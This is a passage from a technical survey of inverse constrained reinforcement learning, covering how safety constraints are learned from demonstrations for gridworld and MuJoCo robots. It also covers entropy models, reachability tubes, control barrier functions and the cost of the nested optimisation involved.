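Anwar and colleagues tested the method on one grid and two MuJoCo robots, Half-Cheetah and Ant. On the 11 × 11 grid, an agent moves around a track and earns 3 points each time it enters a tile with a dollar sign. The designer wants it to drive clockwise, but an agent that optimizes only the reward steps back and forth on one such tile. For both robots, the constraint was a wall at −3 on the axis of travel, behind the starting point, because they move backwards more easily than forwards.

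| Task | Expert trajectories | Steps in each | Hidden units in classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid track | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Ant | 45 | 500 | 40 + 40 |

The researchers compared the method with two others. The first trains an ordinary binary classifier to separate expert trajectories from the unconstrained agent's. The second adds $\log\zeta$ to the known reward, adapting generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a policy learns to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's. The maximum-entropy method and the GAIL variant both matched the expert's reward and violation rate per time step, and the binary classifier did much worse. The study gives these results as training curves, over five seeds for the grid and ten for the robots.

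The two methods that had tied performed differently in the transfer experiments. The researchers used the constraints learned from Ant to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple Point robot. Point was rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units, a path that runs through the forbidden area. Only the maximum-entropy constraint led to expert-level performance. With the constraints from the other two methods, the agents committed no violations but learned to avoid so much that they earned less than an agent trained with no constraint, even though a violation ended the episode. The GAIL variant's constraint was good enough for imitating the expert but not for training a different agent.

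Ant's observation includes leg joints that Point does not have, so the researchers retrained the classifier on Ant's two position coordinates alone before transferring it to Point. This shows that a learned wall can carry over to another body once someone has chosen the right coordinates. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) repeated both transfers with ten seeds. The method of Anwar and colleagues again did far better than the GAIL variant, and the paper's own method did slightly better still.

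### When chance affects the outcome

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like the grid formula, is restricted to deterministic dynamics. An example from Gleave and Toyer shows what goes wrong when transitions are random. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. A natural extension of the model weights each trajectory by $e^{R}$ times the probability of its transitions. Without discounting, the safe path has a weight of $e$, the successful shortcut $e/2$ and the failed shortcut almost zero. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the safe path two thirds of the time, reaches the goal by the shortcut one third of the time, and almost never fails. No policy can achieve this, because the shortcut fails half the time.

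In constraint learning, this error produces false constraints. A sensible expert never gambles on the shortcut, but under the model a third of all runs include a successful shortcut. Ten demonstrations without a successful shortcut then have a probability of less than 2%, so under the model they are strong evidence that the shortcut is forbidden.

The cause is that the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy, which McPherson and colleagues used on their grid, counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices:

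$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{causal}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

With causal entropy, the model compares the gamble's average outcome, −49.5, with the safe path's outcome of 1. At an entropy weight of 1, it gives the gamble a probability of about $10^{-22}$, so the expert's avoidance of the gamble is not evidence of a constraint. In a deterministic environment, the two kinds of entropy give the same model.

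### Soft values for real-valued actions

Baert and colleagues adapted causal entropy to continuous control by describing each step with a vector of non-negative features $\phi(s,a)$. Their policy maximises reward plus causal entropy, while its expected total for each feature must not exceed the expert's. Each feature has a Lagrange multiplier, and the weighted sum $\lambda\cdot\phi(s,a)$ serves as the learned cost. The best policy comes from the same backward recursion as on a grid, known as the soft Bellman equations, with the learned cost, a discount factor and the entropy weight added:

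$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

The log-sum-exp in the formula for $V$ is a soft version of a maximum. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, then $V$ is 1.31 at $\beta=1$ and 1.000005 at $\beta=0.1$. An ordinary Bellman equation uses the maximum, which is 1.

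When actions are real-valued vectors, the sum becomes an integral:

$$V(s) = \beta\log\int e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}\,da = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\left[\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{q(a|s)}\right],$$

where $q$ is any distribution that covers all the actions. The last expression suggests an estimate from sampled actions, but at a small $\beta$ a few high-value actions dominate the average, and a modest sample may miss them. Baert and colleagues use a different identity. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives $V(s) = Q(s,a) - \beta\log\pi(a|s)$ for every action, so an average of the right-hand side over the policy's own actions can replace the integral. For a policy that is not yet optimal, this average is the value of that policy, which is lower than the optimum. They then train the policy with PPO.

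The change from a sum to an integral also changes the meaning of the entropy weight $\beta$, so a value that works on a grid has no direct equivalent on a robot. With eight discrete moves, entropy is at most $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ per step. With eight motor commands, each between −1 and 1, the maximum is $8\log 2 \approx 5.5$, and it changes if the commands are expressed in different units.

The full algorithm first trains an unconstrained policy. It then pre-trains a feature network on trajectories from this policy and the expert, so that the original data can be reconstructed from the features. After that, it alternates between improving the policy and taking a gradient step on the multipliers and the feature network. This gradient is again the difference between an expert average and a policy average.

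Baert and colleagues tested the effect of randomness on a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of taking its chosen action. As these random moves became more frequent, their method earned slightly less reward and committed slightly more violations, while the two methods based on ordinary entropy deteriorated more. The result supports the theory, but their simulated robots were deterministic, so causal entropy cannot explain why their method also did better on several of them. That advantage may come from the feature network or other details of training.

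Small random disturbances may not matter much. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the dynamics of MuJoCo robots, methods based on ordinary entropy generally kept working until the noise reached a scale of 0.1. In some cases, moderate noise even reduced violations by making the learned constraints stricter. This noise moves a robot slightly off course at every step. The choice of entropy matters much more in Gleave and Toyer's example, where a single chance event determines whether the result is success or disaster.

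### A distribution over feasibility

The classifier of Anwar and colleagues returns a single score for each state-action pair, regardless of how much evidence supports it. The variational method of Liu and colleagues gives each pair a probability distribution over its feasibility $\phi(s,a)$, which is now a number between 0 and 1. A neural network outputs two positive numbers, $u$ and $v$, which define a Beta distribution with mean $u/(u+v)$. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03.

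The network learns an approximation $q$ to the ideal distribution, given the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\,|\,\phi)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\phi|\mathcal{D})\,\|\,p(\phi)\big].$$

The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood, with feasibilities drawn from the Beta distributions. The second term keeps these distributions close to a chosen prior $p(\phi)$, which regularises both the average strictness of the constraint and its spread. The algorithm trains the policy by drawing feasibilities and using $1-\phi$ as the cost.

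Liu and colleagues approximate the KL term by summing its values at individual state-action pairs in the data. Far from the data, the network extrapolates the spread of each Beta distribution, and nothing forces that spread to grow. Because the distributions are separate, they also cannot represent a belief that exactly one of two regions is forbidden. The Bayesian method that Papadimitriou and colleagues use on grids can represent such a belief because it samples whole constraint maps.

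Subramanian and colleagues object that earlier methods use only the mean of such a distribution, which does not measure confidence. Their method instead uses the quantile for a confidence level the user chooses. At 90% confidence, Beta(9, 1) yields a feasibility of 0.77 and Beta(90, 10) yields about 0.86, so more evidence allows a looser constraint. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations. The confidence level is only as reliable as the learned distribution. The method also still assumes an optimal expert and a known reward.

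### Guarantees and assumptions

Baert and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges on a grid when the number of actions is finite, the features are fixed and the policy adapts faster than the multipliers. If the true cost is a weighted sum of those features with non-negative weights, the final policy's expected cost is no higher than the expert's, because the policy does not exceed the expert on any feature. The proof does not cover real-valued actions or a feature network that changes during training, so it does not apply to the robot experiments.

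Even where the algorithm converges, the learned constraint may be wrong. States that neither the expert nor the policy visits contribute nothing to the gradient, so their scores depend on the network's initial weights, earlier training and extrapolation. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses this lack of coverage by generating new demonstrations where they would be most informative. It represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and fits it using the conditions that a demonstration must satisfy if it is optimal under the constraint. This avoids the partition function but relies on demonstrators who optimise well.

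Another open question is how to set the entropy weight. Baert and colleagues varied it by a factor of 1,000 and ran ten seeds at each setting. The violation rates in the table are the fraction of time steps with a constraint violation.

| Entropy weight $\beta$ | Half-Cheetah, reward | Swimmer, violation rate | Pendulum, violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,895 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 4,085 | 0.002 | 0.11 |
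| 0.001 | 3,499 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 2,377 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On Swimmer, changing the setting tenfold in either direction turns an almost perfect policy into one that violates the constraint on at least one step in nine. Ant and Walker had no violations at any setting, so the sensitivity depends on the task. Choosing the best row in the table requires knowing the true constraint, which is unavailable in a real application. The reward column also depends on the true constraint, because evaluation episodes ended at the first violation.

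The method also assumes that the reward is known, and recent work such as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* still does. If the reward is wrong, the method represents the difference between the demonstrations and the behavior that the reward favors as a constraint. Suppose the reward in a driving task depends only on speed, but the human drivers also save fuel. The classifier will then learn that high speeds are forbidden, and this false limit will still apply to a driver with no reason to save fuel.

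The maximum-entropy model also assumes that mistakes are random and become exponentially rarer the more reward they lose. Liu and colleagues inserted random actions into the demonstrations until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories broke the true constraint. The learned policies violated the constraint more often as this share grew. Anwar and colleagues' method performed best, but even its performance dropped sharply at 80%.

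### Human demonstrations and a Q-learning alternative

Some recent methods learn a safe policy without recovering the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train maximum-entropy policies that comply with several types of demonstrated constraint. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), they follow this with a Q-learning method called SafeQIL. They object that multiplying scores along a trajectory, as earlier methods do, is too strict. If a classifier gives every step a score of 0.99, a trajectory of 1,000 steps scores 0.00004. One doubtful step can also give a whole trajectory a low score, so an agent gets no credit for returning to safety.

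SafeQIL judges each step separately. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones, and the agent receives

$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s) .$$

SafeQIL uses a reward that is close to the task reward in familiar states and is a penalty in unfamiliar ones. An action that leads back to familiar states can therefore have a high value. A second term in the training objective discourages giving an unfamiliar state a higher value than a similar demonstrated one. SafeQIL learns its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm built on the soft Bellman equations. It does not distinguish forbidden states from states that the expert had no reason to visit, so it produces no constraint that could be transferred to another agent.

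Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded a person using a keyboard to produce 40 trajectories for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They then trained each method with three seeds. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average cost. For the method of Anwar and colleagues, it gives the results from whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

| Task | Person | SAC, no constraint | Anwar and colleagues | Variational method | SafeQIL |
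|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach goals | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Point, circle | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Car, press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Car, push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

The variational method did very well on the circle task, where the only constraint is a fixed boundary, much like the walls in the MuJoCo tests. On the goal task, which has several obstacles, it was less safe than agents trained without any constraint. On the two car tasks, it reduced the cost but failed to do the tasks. SafeQIL was more consistent, but it also earned negative rewards with the car, and its cost for pressing buttons varied enormously between seeds. The person completed all four tasks without incurring any cost, so the methods did not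 fail because the tasks were impossible.

The study also tested larger datasets of up to 320 trajectories on the goal and box tasks. Nearly all the methods generally got worse with more data. On the goal task with 320 trajectories, SafeQIL's average cost plus one standard deviation slightly exceeded the same figure for unconstrained SAC. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so the data contained different actions for very similar states. They did not test this explanation separately, and the GAIL-based method partly recovered with the largest dataset. Scobee and Sastry found the opposite on their grid, where more demonstrations meant fewer false constraints. Their demonstrations came from the maximum-entropy model itself, so each new one fitted the algorithm's assumptions.

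## What theory says changes with dimension and dynamics

A simulated robot has many more state variables than a gridworld agent, and it often cannot stop or turn back immediately. Theorists can treat these two differences separately. A researcher could change either one alone, by building a very large grid or by giving the agent momentum on a small one.

### How fast the table grows

Tabular methods store a value for every state. If each of $n$ variables has $k$ bins, the table has $k^n$ cells. With ten bins per variable, a position on a floor, which has two coordinates, takes 100 cells, while the 18 numbers that describe Half-Cheetah take $10^{18}$. At eight bytes per cell, that table would fill eight million one-terabyte drives. Value iteration recalculates every state's value from the values of its possible successors. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026),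 one sweep takes time proportional to $k^{2n}$ times the number of actions, so computation grows even faster than storage. If each action has only one possible outcome, as in a deterministic simulator, the exponent falls to $n$.

As dimension grows, demonstrations become sparse just as quickly. Anwar and colleagues' ten Half-Cheetah trajectories contain 10,000 steps, so they visit at most one cell in $10^{14}$. In gridworlds, the algorithms marked harmless cells as forbidden where demonstrations were sparse, and the Half-Cheetah demonstrations are sparse nearly everywhere.

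A cleverer choice of cells does not help in the worst case. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, considered problems with $n$ state variables and $m$ action variables, in which rewards and transition probabilities change only gradually from one point to the next (the technical condition is Lipschitz continuity). An algorithm may query the reward of any state-action pair and the probability density of any next state. It must then return the optimal value of every state to within an error of $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the number of queries it needs is at least proportional to

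$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m} .$$

The exponent, $2n+m$, is the number of coordinates in a query, which consists of a state, an action and a next state. An algorithm that makes fewer queries than the bound leaves many small regions of this space unsampled. An adversary can then shift a little probability in those regions towards better next states. The algorithm receives the same answers for the original problem and the altered one, but their optimal values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. For Half-Cheetah, with six action variables, the exponent is 42, and halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by about 4.4 trillion. If the effect of the starting state fades quickly, $1-\gamma$ is no longer squared, but the exponent stays the same. Known discretisation methods need about this many queries, so little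 improvement is possible.

The theorem does not apply literally to MuJoCo, because a deterministic simulator has no transition density. If the adversary alters the reward instead, the same kind of argument gives an exponent of $n+m$, which is 24 for Half-Cheetah. The bound also concerns the value of every state, whereas a robot needs good actions only in the states it is likely to reach. The original paper extended the bound to finding a near-optimal policy. In *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) conceded that their argument for this step was insufficient, although they still thought the result likely.

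### Guarantees that lapse without a table

Neural networks avoid the table by giving similar states similar values, but several guarantees, including convergence, depend on the table. On a grid, each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With an approximator, the error can grow instead. Suppose a single weight $w$ gives state A the value $w$ and state B the value $2w$. A always leads to B and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is $w = 0$. Updating A alone replaces $w$ with $\gamma \cdot 2w$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.8, so an initial error of 1 grows to about 357 after ten updates.

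The equivalence between a cost limit and an adjustable penalty may also fail when a neural network represents the policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. Any average of two such descriptions belongs to some third policy, which makes the problem convex and gives the limit and penalty versions the same optimal value. A network of fixed size may be unable to represent that third policy, and then the two values can differ.

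In continuous control, researchers also can no longer check every state. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a low loss on sampled states guarantees nothing about the states between them. Near the boundary of the safe region, even a small error can cause an unsafe state to be labeled safe.

Still, PPO learns to make Half-Cheetah run, so the real task must be easier than the worst case. Smoothness may be part of the reason. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a lower exponent when higher derivatives are also bounded, though a foot striking the ground changes the forces on a robot abruptly. Low effective dimension, where only a few variables or combinations of them matter, may help more. The economist John Rust showed that randomly sampled grid points can avoid exponential growth under certain assumptions. But according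 to *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations* (2023), a later proof by Bray limits this to problems in which almost all the state variables behave like memoryless noise, unlike a robot's joint angles. Planning from simulated futures needs no grid, but the economics survey cites a worst-case bound of $2^H$ simulator calls for planning $H$ steps ahead, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 steps.

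Half-Cheetah's wall depends on a single coordinate, so ten bins would be enough to map it roughly if the relevant coordinate were known. The policy solver would still have to handle all 18 coordinates.

### When failure becomes unavoidable

Whether a moving robot is in danger of hitting a wall depends on its speed and brakes as well as where the wall is. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* gives the example of a robot driving straight at a wall. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $u$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2u)$ to stop. At 2 m/s, a robot that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m, and one that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m. If both are travelling at that speed 1 m from the wall, neither has hit anything yet, but the robot with weaker brakes will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s even if it brakes fully at once.

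The failure set contains only the states in which the robot has already hit the wall. The backward reachable tube also includes every state from which it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the tube for the worst possible disturbance, such as the least favourable gust of wind, within a given time horizon. In the braking example, the failure set depends only on position, but the tube also depends on speed and on the brakes. A constraint on one state variable can therefore produce a tube that depends on several. These extra variables make the safe states harder to compute. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the time reachability analysis needs to compute them grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

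### Which set the demonstrations reveal

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) ask which of these sets constraint learning recovers. They first prove that an expert who must never enter the failure set has exactly the same optimal policies as one who must never enter the tube. A policy that enters the tube goes on to fail, so a policy that never fails never enters the tube. The tube also contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube never fails. Demonstrations from a perfectly safe expert therefore cannot show which of the two sets the expert was required to avoid.

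The lemma requires a hard constraint, an expert who allows for the worst disturbance, and episodes long enough for failure to occur. An expert who allows only for typical disturbances may pass through the tube without failing, and an expert inside the tube may also avoid failure if the episode ends just before it would occur.

Their theorem identifies the set that a perfect learner would return. The expert maximises reward plus causal entropy under the true constraint. The learner starts with no constraint, finds the best policy for the same objective, and trains the best possible classifier to tell its own states from the expert's. If $\rho(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$, the classifier is

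$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)} .$$

The entropy term makes the learner visit all states, while the expert visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. After one round of learning, $\hat c$ is therefore infinite on the tube and finite everywhere else.

This result assumes exact solvers, unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. It also assumes that the expert sometimes visits every safe state, which rules out the main cause of false constraints on grids, harmless states that the expert never visits. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee in practice, and suggest combining demonstrations of many tasks. Real classifiers also don't clearly separate rare states from forbidden ones. If the learner visits a state 100 times as often as the expert, $\hat c$ is 4.6, and the theorem counts the state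 as safe because this value is finite. A network whose output lies between −1 and 1 cannot distinguish finite from infinite values, so the researcher has to choose a threshold.

The classifier must also receive the variables the tube depends on. If it receives only position, it cannot forbid the robot from being close to the wall at high speed while allowing it to be there at low speed. An expert that slowly approaches the wall visits every permitted position, so the classifier learns the wall itself. This may be why Anwar and colleagues' position-only classifier carried over from Ant to Point.

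To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated a car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moves forward at a speed of 0.6. The control input can raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 in an agile version of the car and 0.7 in a less agile one, and the same limits apply to the turning rate. A disturbance can push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. They collected about 200 expert demonstrations with different starts and goals, and inferred the constraints with the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues. To find the true tubes, they used a numerical solver on a grid of eight million cells, 200 along each dimension.

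The less agile car had the larger tube, and the learned constraint looked similar to the tube for both cars, though this comparison is mainly visual. The paper also plots classification scores over three seeds, but according to the caption, these are computed against the true failure set, so they would not test whether the learned constraint matches the tube. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations, which arise because each additional task requires training another policy.

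The less agile car has a larger tube because of the disturbance, so the experiment does not test momentum. Even that car can cancel its forward speed and stand still, and without the disturbance both tubes would shrink to the obstacle. When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it, while the other car can reverse at only 0.1. A learned constraint should match the larger tube only if the expert guarded against such pushes.

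### Using the constraint on another robot

A tube learned on one robot may be wrong for another. In the braking example, the result depends on which robot has better brakes and how the second robot uses the constraint.

| Learned on | Used on | As a limit on the whole planned trajectory | As a warning about the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brakes (1 m/s²) | Strong brakes (4 m/s²) | too strict | too strict |
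| Strong brakes (4 m/s²) | Weak brakes (1 m/s²) | safe, no stricter than necessary | unsafe |

At 1 m from the wall, the robot with strong brakes could safely approach at 2.8 m/s, but the weak-braked robot's constraint limits it to 1.4 m/s. If the weak-braked robot instead uses the strong-braked robot's constraint, it is allowed to travel at 2 m/s until it is 0.5 m from the wall. If it brakes only at that point, it starts 1.5 m too late and hits the wall at 1.7 m/s. But if it plans a whole trajectory that stays out of the forbidden region, it has to start braking 2 m from the wall, because any later start would end in that region.

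Qadri and colleagues likewise conclude that a constraint from a fully agile system does not make a less agile one too cautious. They also claim that a constraint from a moderately agile system does make a non-agile one too cautious, but this contradicts their assumption that the moderately agile system's tube lies inside the non-agile system's tube. Any trajectory that stays out of the larger tube also stays out of the smaller one, so the borrowed constraint rules out no additional trajectories.

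They propose recovering the failure set itself by learning constraints on several systems and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With the two robots here, this gives the tube of the robot with strong brakes, and that tube still extends 0.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s. The recovered set would shrink nearly to the wall only if one of the robots could stop almost instantly.

### Grids that would reveal the tube

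An agent on an ordinary grid can turn back after any move, so the only cells from which it cannot avoid failure are the forbidden cells themselves. The tube and the failure set are therefore identical. An algorithm that finds one has also found the other, and the experiment cannot show which of the two it would find on a robot.

Adding momentum would separate them. Suppose the state includes a speed in cells per step, and the agent can reduce its speed by at most one before each move. From a speed of 4, it travels 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells before it stops. An agent that can reduce its speed by two before each move travels only 2. Applying a constraint learned from one agent to the other would reproduce the braking example on a grid. A grid of 20 × 20 cells with nine possible speeds along each axis has 32,400 states, few enough for an exact solver.

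Slippery cells can do the same. If an agent slides along a strip of ice until it falls into a hole at the end, every cell of the strip belongs to the tube once the agent is moving toward the hole. If the agent had spiked shoes, the tube would contain only the hole. Random slips need more care, because on McPherson and colleagues' grid any move could go in any direction. In the worst case, slips could carry the agent from any cell into a forbidden one, so the tube would cover the whole grid. A useful design would confine the slips to marked cells or limit the probability of failure, as McPherson and colleagues do with chance constraints.

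### What demonstrations can identify

Even when the dynamics stay the same, demonstrations rarely single out one constraint. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) therefore describes the whole set of minimal cost functions that would explain an expert's policy. The conditions for belonging to this set compare taking each action with following the expert's policy from the same state.

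| Action | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| The expert takes it | same as the expert's |
| The expert avoids it, though it would earn more | higher than the expert's |
| The expert avoids it, and it would earn no more | no higher than the expert's |

Every cost function in this set has the form

$$c(s,a) = \zeta(s,a)\,A(s,a) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $A$ is the extra reward from the action and $\zeta$ is a weight. $V$ is zero for a hard constraint. For a soft constraint, it is the expert's own expected future cost. The extra reward depends on where the action leads, so even a hard constraint inherits errors from the estimated dynamics. One term in Yue, Li and Liu's error bound has a factor of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Their theory mainly covers finite sets of states and actions.

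Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem of learning a reward when the constraints are known. They prove that a learned reward is certain to work under new dynamics and new constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Demonstrations usually leave more ambiguity than that. Suppose a false reward adds 5 points for the action that leads into a room and subtracts 5 for leaving it. Without discounting, these cancel on every route through the room, so the error can't be detected from the demonstrations. If the first action leads somewhere else on another robot, the agent keeps the extra 5 points. The terms in $V$ above cancel in the same way, so a learned soft constraint probably carries a similar risk.

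Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour checked their results on a gridworld, which is a reasonable test of a theorem about finite states. The test does not show how large the errors become when a network learns the reward for a robot. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a learned constraint gives near-optimal results in a new environment. They also report a trade-off between simpler inference and better generalisation.

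### Turning the tube into a safety filter

For a robot whose dynamics stay the same, learning the tube is an advantage. The states outside it form the largest region in which the robot can stay safe indefinitely. A control barrier function $B(x)$ describes such a region by being positive inside it and zero on its boundary. A safety filter then changes the robot's intended control $u$ as little as possible while ensuring that

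$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha B(x) \ge 0 ,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary, but more and more slowly. For the robot with weak brakes, $B$ can be its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. At 2 m/s and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the filter requires no braking at 4 m, at least 0.5 m/s² at 3 m, and the full 1 m/s² at 2 m.

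Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai learn a control barrier function in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. They start with a controller that performs the task but ignores safety, and use a constraint learned from expert demonstrations to label the states it visits as safe or unsafe. A second network learns the barrier function from these labels. The controller, filtered by the barrier function, then replaces the safe-RL policy in the constraint-learning loop. The table compares the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels.

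| System | State variables | Collisions: learned / true labels | Success: learned / true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 2 | 0% / 0% | 80.6% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.2% / 0.6% | 99.8% / 99.4% |
| Car at constant speed | 3 | 1.8% / 0.3% | 97.6% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 17.1% / 1.5% | 77.2% / 98.0% |

The pendulum cannot stop instantly, so its tube is larger than its failure set. The learned constraint correctly marked most of the failure states and most of the states that lead to them. This supports Qadri and colleagues' theory on a system with momentum. For the robot that can stop instantly, the learned constraint covered the obstacle but also distant areas the expert had not visited.

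The quadrotor crashed more than ten times as often with learned labels as with true ones. Part of the gap came from replacing the filter during training with a search over a 100 × 100 grid of controls. Without this shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3%. The quadrotor also had only 60 demonstrations, compared with 100 for the car and 150 for the robot that can stop, so its six state variables may not be the main cause. The results also depend on the threshold for calling a state unsafe, which Yang and Sibai set separately for each system, between 0.3 and 0.6.

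A neural-network barrier function comes with no proof of safety. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* obtains a partial guarantee by defining the function as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a network output that cannot be negative. The function then never labels an observed obstacle as safe, whatever errors the network makes. But this requires knowing where the obstacles are, and constraint learning starts without that knowledge. The dissertation also trains barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables by simulating extreme control inputs from sampled states instead of using a grid. At that size there is no exact tube to compare them with, so the evaluation relies on test runs.

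## What nested optimisation costs

Each time a constraint-learning algorithm changes its constraint, it has to compute how an agent would behave under the new one. This means solving a complete safe-RL problem, usually with a method that already has one loop inside another. The whole calculation takes seconds on a small grid but hours on a simulated robot. With simulated robots, researchers usually stop the inner loops early, and the remaining errors affect the learned constraint.

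### Three problems, one inside another

Kim and colleagues write constraint learning as a game. Let $J(\pi,f)$ be the expected total of $f$ over an episode under policy $\pi$, let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of candidate cost functions. The game is

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{F}}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c).$$

The innermost problem is to train a policy that maximises reward minus penalty, with the cost function and the multiplier $\lambda$ held fixed. The middle problem is to adjust $\lambda$ until the policy's cost is within the limit, which Kim and colleagues set to the expert's cost. The outermost problem is to find a cost function under which the learner incurs more cost than the expert. At the solution, the expert's policy is as close as possible to optimal for the penalised reward.

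In the three-route example, the routes earn −2, −4 and −4, and the expert takes the second. Suppose the cost is 1 on the first route and 0 on the others. At $\lambda = 1$ the first route is still worth −3, so the expert falls short of the best policy by 1. Any $\lambda$ of 2 or more closes the gap, and the second and third routes then tie for best, so neither the multiplier nor the optimal policy is unique. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same difficulty in inverse RL, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The outer problem may need a rule for choosing among several optimal policies before it is well defined. Adding an entropy term provides such a rule, because it makes the best policy unique.

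Yue and colleagues describe constraint learning as a tri-level problem, while Liu and colleagues call it bilevel in their 2022 benchmark. In the benchmark's robot experiments, PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy and the multiplier on the same batches of trajectories, so it optimises the two inner levels together. The grid version has separate loops for evaluating the policy, improving it and adjusting the multiplier, and each runs until it converges.

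### How an unfinished policy distorts the constraint

The maximum-entropy gradient compares the expert's trajectories with those of $\pi_\theta$, the best policy under the current constraint. In practice, PPO supplies some other policy $\tilde\pi$, which changes the expected gradient by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\tilde\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

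This error is a bias, so collecting more trajectories from $\tilde\pi$ does not reduce it. The table shows its effect in the three-route example before the algorithm has learned any constraint. As before, each gradient is the expert's share of a route minus the policy's.

| Policy used in the gradient | Share of runs on each route | Gradient for each route |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum-entropy policy | 79%, 11%, 11% | −0.79, +0.89, −0.11 |
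| Untrained, chooses at random | 33%, 33%, 33% | −0.33, +0.67, −0.33 |
| Has never found the first route | 0%, 50%, 50% | 0, +0.50, −0.50 |
| Copy of the expert | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |

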